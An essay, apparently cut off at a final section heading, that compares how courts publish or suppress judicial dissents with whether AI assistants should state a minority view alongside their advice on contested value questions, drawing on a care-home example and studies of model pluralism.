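# Should AI systems disclose reasonable disagreement the way courts publish dissents?

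## How courts publish disagreement, and what an assistant could copy

Most higher courts decide cases by a vote of several judges, who often disagree. In some countries, such as the United States and Norway, an outvoted judge may publish a dissent explaining why they would have decided the case differently. In others, such as France, the court issues a single unsigned judgment and the judges keep their disagreements secret.

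Developers of AI assistants, which answer people's questions in conversation and usually run on large language models, face a related choice. When the answer to a question depends on values over which thoughtful people differ, a developer can train the assistant to give one answer, to give an answer together with the best case against it, or to lay out the competing views without choosing between them. Courts have long experience of both publishing disagreement and keeping it secret, and scholars have measured some of the results, so judicial practice is a natural source of evidence. How far that evidence applies to an assistant depends on how much the assistant resembles a court.

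### From vote to published opinion

The nine justices of the United States Supreme Court meet alone after hearing the lawyers. According to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, they speak without interruption, starting with the Chief Justice and continuing in order of seniority, and then vote in the same order. If the Chief Justice is in the majority, the Chief Justice chooses who writes the majority opinion; otherwise the most senior justice in the majority chooses. The majority opinion gives the Court's decision and the reasons most of the justices accept.

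The vote at this meeting is provisional. The author circulates a draft, and the other justices sign on to it or ask for changes. An author who ignores their objections can lose the majority, and on rare occasions a draft dissent wins enough votes to become the opinion of the Court. Smaller shifts are common. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, by Epstein, Landes and Posner, cites a study of the 1969–1985 terms, which found that at least one justice changed sides between the meeting and publication in 36.6% of cases. Switchers generally moved towards the majority. Justice Byron White, for instance, joined the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had first voted with the minority, but left it in only 3.3% of the cases where he had first voted with the majority. Published dissents therefore omit some of the original disagreement, either because colleagues persuaded a justice or because the justice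 decided the point was not worth contesting.

Any justice may also write a concurrence, which accepts the outcome but adds to the majority's reasons or rejects them. Separate opinions make up a large part of the Court's output. *The Statistics* (2025), the Harvard Law Review's annual survey, lists 58 opinions of the Court, 47 concurrences and 43 dissents for the term that began in October 2024. By the survey's page counts, the average dissent was about 18 pages long, roughly the same as the average opinion of the Court. A dissent of that length is a complete alternative treatment of the case, with its own account of the law.

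The Supreme Court publishes dissents but deliberates in private. No outsider enters the justices' conference, and according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works*, the vote stays secret until the Court announces its decision. Justice Harry Blackmun thought the Court could not function otherwise, because the justices need to be free to say what they first believe and then find out that they were wrong. A published dissent is a finished argument that its author wrote after the discussion and chose to sign. The nearest counterpart in an assistant would be a composed statement of the opposing case. Showing users the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer would be closer to letting the public into the conference.

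Under an older English practice, courts issued no majority opinion. On the Court of King's Bench, each judge delivered his own opinion aloud in turn, a method lawyers call *seriatim*. Bumatay (2024) explains in *The Value of Dissent* that lawyers had to count the votes to learn the outcome, then work out which line of reasoning had prevailed on the winning side to learn the rule. Lord Mansfield became chief justice of that court in 1756 and replaced the separate opinions with a single, anonymous "opinion of the court", partly to give merchants a law they could rely on. According to the New Law Journal, however, judges in the House of Lords kept giving separate speeches, with no judgment of the court, until the United Kingdom set up a Supreme Court in 2009.

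The American arrangement grew out of both methods. The early Supreme Court mostly gave opinions *seriatim*. John Marshall, Chief Justice from 1801 to 1835, wanted the Court to speak with one voice and wrote most of its opinions himself. His colleague William Johnson kept to the older practice, which he had learned on South Carolina's highest court, and wrote about half of the Marshall Court's dissents. In Bumatay's account, this tension led to the present form, in which the Court issues one opinion and each member is free to write separately.

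### Degrees of disclosure

*The Role of Dissenting Opinions*, by the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2007), describes the typical judgment in continental Europe as collective and impersonal, with no named author and no sign of disagreement. French courts and the Court of Justice of the European Union follow this pattern without exception. The political scientist Naurin also lists Austria's constitutional court. The usual reasons are that presenting a single view protects the authority of the law and the independence of judges whose reappointment may depend on governments. Members of France's Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether statutes are constitutional, swear an oath to keep deliberations and votes secret.

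Germany followed the continental pattern until 1970. An act of 21 December that year gave the judges of the Federal Constitutional Court the right to record a differing view in a separate opinion, which the court publishes with its decision. Dieter Grimm, a former member of that court, stresses in *Some Remarks on the Use of Dissenting Opinions in Continental Europe* how narrow the change was. The legislature granted the right only to constitutional judges, because they review the acts of the political branches. Germany's ordinary courts still publish no dissents. In 1968 the members of the country's five supreme courts opposed publishing them by 158 to 65.

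Grimm had long assumed that the vote in the court's first abortion decision was six to two, because two judges published a dissent. When he joined the court and saw the files, he found that it had been five to three. The third judge in the minority had not written anything. So even where the law permits dissent, a judgment without one does not prove that the judges agreed.

Courts can disclose disagreement in several ways that fall between full secrecy and a signed opinion. The German court sometimes publishes the vote without the minority's reasoning, and Grimm recalls judges who agreed to write nothing if the court disclosed the count. In the *Spiegel* case of 1966, before the law allowed dissents, an evenly split court set out both sides' reasoning in the judgment itself. Bentsen, McKenzie and Skiple recount in *Explaining Dissent Rates on a Consensual Danish Supreme Court* that Denmark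 barred its Supreme Court judges from dissenting publicly until 1936, then allowed anonymous dissents, and allowed named ones only from 1958. For those twenty-two years, Danish readers could learn the reasons against a decision but not which judges held them. Readers of an assistant's opposing view are in much the same position, since no named judge stands behind it.

Norway has the longest record of open dissent among these European examples. Its Supreme Court began publishing individual judges' opinions in 1863, according to *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen, 2019). The court had fought proposals for this change in parliament for more than four decades, largely because it feared for its reputation.

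### How often judges dissent

A right to dissent leaves open how often judges will use it, and the rates vary widely.

| Court | Period | Cases with a dissent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms | 62% | Epstein and colleagues |
| US Supreme Court | 2024 term | 57% | *The Statistics* |
| US federal courts of appeals, all cases decided on the merits | 1990–2007 | 2.6% | Epstein and colleagues |
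| US federal courts of appeals, sample of published opinions | 1989–1991 | 7.8% | Epstein and colleagues |
| Supreme Court of Norway | since 2000 | about 20% | Bentsen |
| Supreme Court of Denmark | 2014–2015 | under 10% | Bentsen and colleagues |

The latest American figures look similar to the older ones. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*, a tally of the term that ended in June 2026, reports that the justices divided over the outcome in 32 of 57 decisions.

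The two dissent rates for the courts of appeals, which sit one level below the Supreme Court, differ because they count different cases. The lower rate covers all cases decided on the merits, including some decided without an opinion. The higher rate comes from 1,025 published opinions, and judges tend to publish when a case raises something of interest. By either measure, Supreme Court justices dissent many times more often than appeals judges, even though both groups share a legal training and a constitution.

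Differences of opinion explain only part of why Supreme Court justices dissent more often than appeals judges. The Supreme Court chooses its cases and mostly chooses hard ones, while the courts of appeals must hear the cases brought to them. Epstein and colleagues point out that a justice writes eight to ten majority opinions a year and an appeals judge writes 54, so an appeals judge can less easily spare the time to write a dissent. Appeals judges also normally sit in panels of three, where disagreement is less likely than among nine justices, and a dissent may strain relations with colleagues whose votes the dissenter will need later. Epstein and colleagues call the resulting reluctance "dissent aversion".

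Changes over time support the same conclusion. Bumatay reports dissents in 7% of the US Supreme Court's cases from 1801 to 1940 and in 52% from 1941 to 1997, although the justices had the same right to dissent throughout. The Court gained broad control over its docket in 1925. A 1995 reform gave Norway's Supreme Court similar control over its criminal cases, and dissents rose to a record 29% in 1999 before settling near 20%. The Danish court has no such control. Its judges, including dissenters, also sit together to write the judgment, whereas American justices work in separate chambers and exchange drafts after they have settled on their positions. Habit also plays some part. The UKSC Blog's *Rogue Justice* describes the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, which inherited a centuries-old tradition of separate speeches, as unanimous more often than the top courts of the United States, Canada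 and Australia.

If anything, the comparison suggests that how often an assistant discloses disagreement should depend on the mix of questions it receives, so none of these numbers is a target. An assistant's questions resemble the docket of an ordinary appeals court more than that of a supreme court, because nobody filters out the easy ones first. An assistant that attached an opposing view to 60% of its replies would be inventing disagreement on routine questions, such as those about spreadsheets and recipes.

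### Which questions call for it

The questions at issue here are contested value questions, which agreement on the facts would not settle because the answers depend on how a person weighs values. If everyone accepted the same facts, a dispute over whether a vaccine causes a disease would end, but a dispute over whether the state may require vaccination might continue.

Many real questions contain both kinds of matter. Suppose a woman writes to an assistant about her mother, who is 81, lives alone and has early dementia. Her mother has twice left the gas on but says firmly that she wants to stay in her own home. The daughter lives an hour away and has found a good care home with an available room. She asks whether to move her mother there.

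Much of this is factual, including how likely a serious accident is, how far a new cooker and a daily visit would reduce the danger, and whether the mother understands the risk she is taking. The last question has legal weight, since in many countries an adult who can understand and weigh such a decision has the right to make it, whatever her children think. But even if the daughter and her brother agree on all these points, they may still disagree in ways that further evidence would not resolve. He may think a somewhat shorter life at home is better than a longer one among strangers, while she may think no wish about furniture and a garden justifies a risk of fire. They would also have to decide how much the daughter's own exhaustion should count.

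Reasonable disagreement is disagreement that persists among informed people who reason carefully and in good faith. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known explanation of how it can arise. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he attributed it to the "burdens of judgment", ordinary difficulties in using reason that have nothing to do with stupidity, prejudice or selfishness.

Several of the burdens on his list bear on the care-home question. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may still give them different weights, as the brother and sister do with safety and independence. Concepts such as "home" or "a good life" have unclear boundaries and need interpretation. A person's whole experience shapes how she weighs values, so a nurse who has seen burns and a son who has watched a parent decline in an institution will weigh them differently.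 And there may be strong considerations of different kinds on both sides, with no common scale for comparing them.

Rawls wanted to explain how citizens with different religions and philosophies could share just political institutions. His account applies to smaller questions too, such as family decisions, because the difficulties he listed are general. But it does not make every opinion reasonable. A brother who opposed the care home because its fees would reduce his inheritance would not be disagreeing in good faith. The account also does not imply that there is no right answer, or that every answer is equally good. A person can believe, and argue, that the mother should stay at home while accepting that a careful person could conclude otherwise. Judges who write majority opinions do something similar when they treat a dissenting colleague as competent and honest.

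The parallel with courts is imperfect here because only some judicial disagreements concern values, as in the German abortion case. Others concern the wording of a statute or the reach of an earlier decision, and judges may disagree about these even when their values are similar. Evidence about dissents in general therefore covers more than the disagreements about values that are difficult for an assistant.

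### One question, four replies

The assistant could answer the daughter in at least four ways. It could give one answer and nothing else:

> I would keep her at home for now. She understands the choice and has made it clearly, and you can address the danger you describe by replacing the gas cooker, fitting an alarm and arranging for a carer to visit every day. I would review the decision in three months, or sooner if she has a fall or gets lost.

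It could add a minority view, meaning a reasonable position that the main answer does not adopt, stated with its own reasons:

> I would keep her at home for now, with an electric cooker and a daily carer, since her wish is clear and the risks look manageable. Some people would advise moving her soon. They would argue that she can still settle into a new place and make friends there, but may find it much harder in a year, and they would give more weight to the strain on you. If that fits your situation better, I would seriously consider the room you have found.

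It could set out the views and withhold a verdict:

> Some people would put her independence first and keep her at home, accepting some danger as she does. Others would put her safety first and move her before an accident forces the decision. Still others would start with how much care you can keep up, because care that wears you out will not last. Which of these is closest to how your mother has made her own decisions?

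The fourth way moves the disagreement into the rules that shaped the assistant. Some developers train their models on a model constitution, a written statement of values and rules. Such a document might tell the assistant to give the settled wish of a person with early dementia priority over a moderate gain in safety. It might also mark that rule as contested and record the reasons of those who would have written it differently. The reply could then be short:

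> I suggest keeping her at home for now, with an electric cooker and a daily carer, and reviewing the decision in three months. This advice puts her clear wish ahead of a moderate gain in safety. The developer publishes that priority as a rule, marks it as contested, and gives the reasons on both sides.

Each of these replies roughly matches a judicial practice. The lone answer resembles a French judgment, because the daughter cannot tell from it whether the question was easy or close. The answer with a minority view follows the American form, though in two or three sentences where a justice would take 18 pages. The reply without a verdict resembles the old English practice of separate speeches, except that the English judges also voted, and their votes decided the case. The fourth reply is like a trial judge applying a precedent that a higher court adopted by five votes to four. The trial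 judge follows the majority's rule without reopening the argument, and anyone who wants to know what the four dissenters thought can look it up.

An assistant could also copy the concurrence, in which a judge agrees with the result for a different reason. Someone might agree that the mother should stay at home, but because staying is easy to reverse and selling her house is not. Both reasons support the same advice today. If she began to say that she no longer minded where she lived, her wishes would no longer be a reason to stay, but the difficulty of reversing a sale would still be a reason to wait.

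The minority view in the second reply also mixes facts and values. It makes the factual claim that a person with early dementia settles in more easily now than a year from now. If research showed otherwise, the assistant should drop that claim, even if including it made the reply look balanced. The point about the daughter's strain would still hold, because it depends on how much her life should count.

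### Where a court and an assistant differ

A court that takes a case has to dispose of it. Even a tied vote at the US Supreme Court has a result, because the lower court's decision then stands. An assistant can leave the daughter's question open, so court practice offers little guidance on replies that withhold a verdict.

A judgment also binds the parties. Because the loser must obey it, lawyers worry about whether a published dissent weakens acceptance, the willingness to treat a particular decision as one that should stand. The assistant only advises, so the daughter can ignore it, ask a friend or rephrase the question. Whatever she concludes, her mother may have the legal right to refuse. If a minority view makes the daughter less inclined to follow the main advice, the reply may be at fault, or she may have understood her situation better.

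A dissent is evidence that at least one member of a court studied the same case and came to a different conclusion. The vote also gives a rough measure of how close the question was, since a five-to-four split suggests a closer question than eight to one. When one model writes both the answer and the minority view, there is no vote to provide that measure. The daughter cannot tell whether "some people would advise" in the second reply refers to half of all geriatric nurses or a handful.

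Courts also work in public, and their opinions stay on file for later lawyers to cite. The daughter's exchange is private, and no later reply has to follow it. But unlike a litigant, she can immediately ask for the best argument on the other side. That makes a missing minority view easier to recover, provided she suspects there is one.

Finally, a court hears both parties before it rules, but the assistant hears only the daughter. Her mother has not described her own days or said what she thinks about the gas cooker, so the assistant must rely on a summary from someone who is tired and frightened for her. If the assistant's main advice had been to take the room in the care home, the mother's side would have appeared only in a minority view.

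## The case for stating the minority view beside the answer

One of the sample replies to the daughter recommended keeping her mother at home, then explained in fewer than sixty words why some people would move her soon. Supporters of this form think the assistant should commit to an answer, because the daughter asked for advice. They think it should also state the best case for the answer it rejected, because she knows things about her family that might make that case the stronger one.

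Stating the minority view beside the answer copies the practice of publishing dissents, which American judges have long defended. Some of their reasons require only a question with two serious sides, so they also apply to an AI assistant. The reasons that depend on having a second judge are harder to apply.

### The judges' reasons

In *The Utility of Separate Judicial Opinions in Appellate Courts of Last Resort*, Flanders (1999), a justice of the Rhode Island Supreme Court, put honesty first among the reasons for separate opinions. He argued that when judges disagree, separate opinions are the only truthful record of what the judges think. A court that hides its dissents can decide a case by one vote and let the parties, their lawyers and the public believe it was unanimous. He added that unanimity carries more weight on a court whose members feel free to dissent, because readers can then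 trust that it is real.

An assistant that gives a single answer may hide how far informed people disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. Twenty-five US physicians chose an option in every case, and in 24 cases neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The researchers also put each case ten times to each of 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Eleven of the 12 gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases, and a model's consistency had almost no relation to how evenly the physicians split. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended a single option.

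A patient who takes such a dilemma to several doctors may well hear both recommendations, but will usually hear only one from asking one of these models several times. The study does not show how often doctors disagree about everyday medical questions, because the researchers designed the cases to be hard and the physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres.

Honesty therefore gives an assistant a reason to state the minority view. But while a dissenting judge reports her own view, an assistant has to report other people's, and it can get them wrong. Flanders's point about unanimity carries over if an assistant states opposing views only where informed people disagree. Users can then take the absence of an opposing view as a sign that the question is fairly settled, which they couldn't do if the assistant added one to every answer.

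Dissents also protect the losing side's arguments. Flanders describes how a judge writing for a unanimous court can comfortably frame the loser's case to suit the result, refuting some arguments and ignoring others. A reader cannot tell whether the best points "were left on the cutting-room floor". A dissenter who believes in those points will put them back. In *The Practice of Dissent in the Supreme Court* (1996), the legal scholar Kevin Stack argued that the Court's authority also depends partly on its having deliberated. Because the justices deliberate in secret, published dissents let the public see that they did.

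In the daughter's case, her absent mother's arguments most need protection, though the assistant knows them only second-hand. Stack's argument applies less well to a model, because a model can write an opposing paragraph after it has produced its answer. Unlike a second judge's dissent, that paragraph does not show that the opposing reasons had a chance to change the answer.

Charles Evans Hughes gave the best-known defence of dissent in 1928, two years before he became Chief Justice. He called it an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day", written for a later court that may correct the majority's mistake. Donald (2019), in *Judicial Independence, Collegiality, and the Problem of Dissent in Multi-Member Courts*, describes some dissents as prophecies of change in the law. Donald, a federal appeals judge, also recounts a dissent that gave later courts no reasoning to use. In *Buck v. Bell*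 (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that mandated the sterilisation of people the state classed as "mental defectives". Only Justice Pierce Butler disagreed, and the published record of his view reads, in full, "Mr. Justice Butler dissents."

An assistant that adds only "some people would disagree" is dissenting without reasons, as Butler did. If it includes the reasons, the minority view can help the daughter when she reviews her decision in three months. If her own health had failed by then, she would know which argument for moving her mother had become stronger. She could not correct the rule for everyone, as Hughes had in mind, because nobody else reads her conversation.

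Dissents make majority opinions harder to write, and their defenders count this as an advantage. Justice William Brennan made this argument in *In Defense of Dissents* (1986), as did Ginsburg in her lecture. According to Flanders, the majority tightens its analysis, drops the arguments most open to attack, rewrites loose wording and admits limits to its ruling. It can do this because its author sees the dissent before publication. If an assistant adds an opposing view after finishing its answer, the answer stays the same. To get the benefit, a developer would have to make the model draft the opposing case first, then revise its answer in response.

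Justice Antonin Scalia described another advantage in a 1994 lecture that inspired much of Flanders's article. A dissenter can address just the points he thinks important and express as much doubt or indignation as he feels, while the author of a majority opinion has to accommodate colleagues. AI assistants face a similar problem when one answer has to satisfy readers with opposed values, and they often end up saying that the decision depends on many factors. If an assistant states the minority view separately, both that view and the main answer can be definite.

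### How much of a disagreement an answer covers

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding goal for language models than adding one minority view. It calls this goal Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The paper defines an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if nearly everyone would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. All the reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it presents or synthesises all of them.

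This test of reasonableness is looser than Rawls's, because a view can pass it just by being popular. A widely shared prejudice would pass unless someone filtered it out, which Sorensen and colleagues allow. They also warn that a badly drawn window can lead to false balance, where two views are presented as comparably supported when they are not.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a score. For a model *M* and a question *x*:

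coverage(*M*, *x*) = (number of views in *W(x)* that the response covers) ÷ (total number of views in *W(x)*)

A model's overall score is its average coverage across all the questions, so the maximum is 1.

To find the views, the researchers recruited 1,208 people representative of the United States by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person received three of 60 questions, wrote a short statement of their position on each, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. A response counted as covering a view if the group holding that view gave it an average rating of at least 4.

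On one question, whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights, the participants fell into six groups. About 61% wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted the need for regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms. OpenAI's o4-mini covered only these two views, so it scored 2/6, or 0.33. The researchers also calculate a weighted score, which counts each view by the share of people who hold it, and o4-mini's was 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. The other seven models scored zero because no group felt that their answers mostly represented it.

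Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used an AI judge to score three newer models on the 15 most political questions. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a modified version of the benchmark and instructed it to give several perspectives. All of these models now have successors.

| Models | Questions | Who judged coverage | Score (unweighted) | Source |
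|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from 2024–2025 | All 60 | People holding each view | 0.35–0.42 | Poole-Dayan and colleagues |
| The same eight models | 15 political | People holding each view | 0.22–0.36 | Poole-Dayan and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | 15 political | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.35 | Poole-Dayan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 political | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.33 | Poole-Dayan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 political | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | Poole-Dayan and colleagues |
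| GPT-5.4 | 60, modified benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | Fu and colleagues |

No model scored close to 1, and on the political questions the newer models scored no higher than the older ones. The comparison is rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it ranked the original eight models much as people did, overrated one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.10.

The low scores are weaker evidence against short answers than they seem. Participants typically split into seven to ten groups, so a response that covered one view on every question would average only 0.17, and one that covered exactly two would average about 0.34, a little below the eight models' mean of 0.39. An assistant that gave one answer and one minority view would therefore score poorly on this measure, however well it presented them. It could do very well on the weighted score. Covering only the largest group on every question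 would score 0.52, and only one of the eight models, DeepSeek V3, scored higher, at 0.53. A response that represented the largest group and any one other group would have scored higher than all eight.

Some of the groups are tiny, and only about 60 people answered each question. On a question about diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four views and scored 0.25, but its weighted score was 0.017, which corresponds to one participant. The groups also overlap. People approved 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so some of the views are variants of one another that a short answer could merge.

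Coverage also doesn't measure whether an answer makes up views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, therefore also ask for evidence of validity, meaning that people hold the views an answer presents. Suppose people hold four views about the care home, and an answer states three, one of which nobody holds. Its coverage is 2/4, or 0.5, and the valid share of its views is 2/3, or 0.67. Validity matters more for an assistant that adds a single minority view, because omitting a fourth view may do the daughter little harm, but an objection that nobody holds could mislead her about how people see her choice.

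Mentioning a consideration is much easier than representing the people who act on it. Chandak and colleagues checked the models' explanations for the values behind each option, such as respect for the patient's wishes and avoidance of harm, and found average coverage of 0.86. The models named values on both sides and then usually recommended the same option as before. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares AI-written book reviews with human ones. Across many reviews, the best model mentioned 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' whole perspectives. A sentence such as "her independence matters too" could count as coverage in the medical study, but it would not be a dissent because it doesn't argue for the other result.

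Users can also narrow an answer without meaning to. The experiments in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* show that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. A daughter who writes that she has found a good care home with an available room has partly revealed which way she leans. If the pattern holds for questions like hers, people who already lean one way will hear the least of the opposing case. An explicit rule to include a minority view on contested questions could counteract this.

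### Agreement on the advice, disagreement on the reasons

People can also agree on what to do but disagree about why. When judges do this, they write concurrences. Flanders counts concurrences as a type of dissent because they also reject part of the majority's reasoning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explored this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). For example, people may support the same law protecting endangered species because they care about duties to nature, the stability of ecosystems or the medicines that a rare plant could yield, without settling which reason is right.

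An assistant could report such an agreement. Suppose the daughter and her brother both accept a three-month trial at home with a daily carer. He accepts it because it follows their mother's wish, and she accepts it because it will show whether a carer makes the house safe enough. The assistant can tell her that the plan makes sense from both points of view. It can also warn her that the agreement will break down if their mother starts wandering out at night, because his reason for keeping their mother at home would still hold but hers would not. The siblings could then decide in advance what to do.

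Sunstein, however, saw value in leaving the deepest reasons unstated, because people can then cooperate without anyone having to give up a conviction. That reasoning suits an assistant drafting a letter for the whole family to sign. It applies less in a private conversation with the daughter, who needs to know how firm the agreement is.

### When one word has several meanings

Some disagreements never reach the user because the assistant has already settled on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how this bypasses the ways people ordinarily argue over meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue under a law against books that depict "sex acts". Teachers, parents and librarians could reasonably have disagreed about which books that phrase covers.

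People and institutions fix meanings all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one to be useful. They worry more about models because so many people consult the same system that its choice of meaning spreads widely, and because users may treat a fluent answer as final where they would argue with a friend's. When a court or professional body defines a term, it usually follows a recognisable procedure, and others can challenge the people responsible. Dissents add to that protection by preserving the rejected meaning, and the arguments for it, for anyone who wants to revive it.

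The daughter might ask whether her mother is "safe" at home. That could mean that a serious accident is unlikely, or that her mother is entitled to accept the remaining danger. An assistant that adopts the first meaning without saying so will lean towards the care home and present a value judgment as a finding about risk. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this kind of substitution "normative smuggling". The assistant could include the second meaning as the minority view and explain in one sentence how its advice would change.

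Their argument is conceptual. They collect examples but do not measure how often models collapse ambiguity or how much harm this causes. They also describe "coalition fracture", in which a model gives a precise meaning to a term whose vagueness had allowed people to work together. Spelling out two meanings could have the same effect, for much the same reason Sunstein gave for staying silent.

### Whether added views only add length

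Critics can object that extra views make answers longer without making them better. Donald lists a similar institutional drawback of dissent in courts, where majority opinions get longer because the majority has to reinforce its reasoning. Sorensen and colleagues concede that Overton pluralism requires long responses. But models' answers already have some of that length. The analysis in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* suggests that training models to be helpful shifts them towards longer responses that combine information from several shorter ones.

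Fu and colleagues show how the problem behind this objection can occur and how a developer can prevent it. They trained a small, three-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The main reward was for covering a reference list of views, which a language model had written and people had reviewed. Without a reward for keeping the views distinct, the model's responses kept getting longer. When the researchers added a small reward for distinctness, the length levelled off. On questions with five reference views, the match with the reference list was 54.6 with the extra reward and 53.9 without it, so the longer responses covered no more of the list. Distinctness can also be given too much weight, as the match fell to 43.7 when it counted as much as coverage.

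Those responses aimed to cover five or more views. A single minority view needs much less space, but the assistant has to choose which one to include. The most common alternative may not be the most useful. The daughter needs the view that could change what she does about the care home room, since another family may take it while she decides.

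## The case for speaking with one voice

An assistant could also leave out the minority view and give the daughter only the best answer it can work out, much as a French court would. Supporters of this approach can accept that thoughtful people disagree about care homes. They think that including the disagreement makes advice harder to use and can make a weak objection look strong. Judges have made related arguments about dissents for more than two centuries.

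### Marshall, Jefferson and Hand

Salamone (2014), in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion*, explains that John Marshall ended the US Supreme Court's practice of issuing separate opinions to increase its legitimacy, meaning lasting support for its right to decide. The Court grew much stronger during his time as Chief Justice. The single opinion may have helped, but so may Marshall's skill with his colleagues. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Dissents in the Early Court* (2023), he usually framed the justices' discussions in a way that persuaded the others. President Thomas Jefferson appointed William Johnson in 1804, hoping he would challenge Marshall, and a year later Johnson wrote the Court's first formal dissent.

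Jefferson never accepted Marshall's practice. In a letter to Thomas Ritchie (December 25, 1820), he complained of opinions "huddled up in conclave", perhaps by a majority of one, and delivered as if they were unanimous. Federal judges serve for life, and Jefferson had concluded that Congress could not in practice remove them by impeachment. That left public opinion as the only check on them, and the public could not assess them without knowing what each one thought. In a letter to Justice William Johnson (1823), he asked why every judge should not give an opinion from the bench, "if only by yea or nay". This would also show the public whether a ruling was unanimous, and so how much authority it carried.

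An assistant has no individual judges to hold to account, so the argument about accountability is weak here. The argument about authority applies directly, because the daughter, too, would benefit from knowing how close the question was.

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, warned in 1958 that disunity "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which the authority of judges largely depends. In the passage that Salamone quotes, Hand explains that people who see judges disagree realise that even the best qualified are unsure of the answer, and then feel free to ignore it if they are fairly sure that nobody will catch them.

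Hand and Jefferson agreed about what a dissent reveals, but Jefferson wanted citizens to take it into account and Hand feared they would. Hand's fear makes sense for a court because its judgments bind even people who think they are wrong, although studies of whether dissent makes people less willing to accept a judgment have had mixed results. The fear applies less to an assistant's advice, which the daughter is free to ignore.

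Judges have found it hard to follow Hand's view consistently. In an 1895 dissent, Justice Edward White wrote that an elaborate dissent could only weaken the majority's opinion. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), warned that a split decision could undermine public confidence in the Court. Charles Evans Hughes conceded that dissents "detract from the force of judgment" but defended them because he thought it worse for a court of last resort to suppress strong disagreement.

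### What judges tell the loser

Hand did not explain why the authority of judges should depend on unity. Shapiro (1994), in *Judges as Liars*, offers a reason. Courts settle conflicts between parties, so judges must explain the result to the loser. According to Shapiro, judges in every modern legal system say, "You lost because the law required that you should lose," rather than that they chose the result they thought better for society. But wherever rulings guide later cases, judges sometimes make new law, and then the statement is false. Shapiro calls this lying, but he neither defends nor condemns it, because he thinks judges cannot do their job without it.

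As Naurin points out, a dissent makes it hard to believe that a judgment followed naturally from the law and the facts, because the judges themselves disagree. He thinks a court can lose authority this way even if the prospect of a dissent made its judgment better. He sees the same problem for committees and boards that claim authority based on expertise.

Assistants can also be tempted to present a value judgment as a factual conclusion. Advice to keep a mother with dementia at home sounds firmer if it seems to follow from facts about the disease than if it depends on ranking her wish to stay there above her safety. Courts may need their decisions to seem inevitable in order to settle disputes peacefully. An assistant that only advises doesn't have that excuse, so the case for giving a single answer has to be that it is more useful or more accurate.

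### Secrecy as protection

Issuing a single judgment also protects judges from pressure. Judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union serve six-year terms that governments can renew. Dunoff and Pollack (2026), in *Understanding the European Courts*, report that these judges regard the single judgment and secret deliberation as safeguards. A government that does not know how a judge voted cannot punish the judge for the vote by refusing a second term.

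Judges on the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, who write separate opinions in about two-thirds of cases, also used to serve renewable terms. By the late 1990s, governments had begun to drop judges who had ruled against them or written separately. The member states later switched to single nine-year terms and kept the right to dissent, so secrecy is not the only possible protection. Koen Lenaerts, the president of the EU court, doubts that the Strasbourg system leaves judges more independent, because he says a judge nearing the end of a single term may start negotiating with the government about the next job.

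Critics of the EU court think that speaking with one voice makes its reasoning vaguer, because judges who must agree on one text tend to settle on whatever all of them can accept. David Edward, a former member, recalled the saying that a camel is a horse designed by a committee, and added that some of the court's judgments "are camels". Perju (2009), in *Reason and Authority in the ECJ*, wants the court to allow separate opinions so that it can establish a new relationship with the European public. Rasmussen and Rasmussen, in *Comment on Katalin Kelemen*, expect that lifting the ban on separate opinions would improve the judgments. Dunoff and Pollack accept that some judgments are unclear but think the court has still built a dynamic body of law.

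Issuing a single opinion can protect judges who are seeking a second term, but that argument doesn't apply to AI models, which don't face reappointment. The drawback still applies, because an assistant that tells everyone the decision depends on many factors is giving the kind of muddled compromise a court can produce when its judges must agree on one text.

### A result without a shared reason

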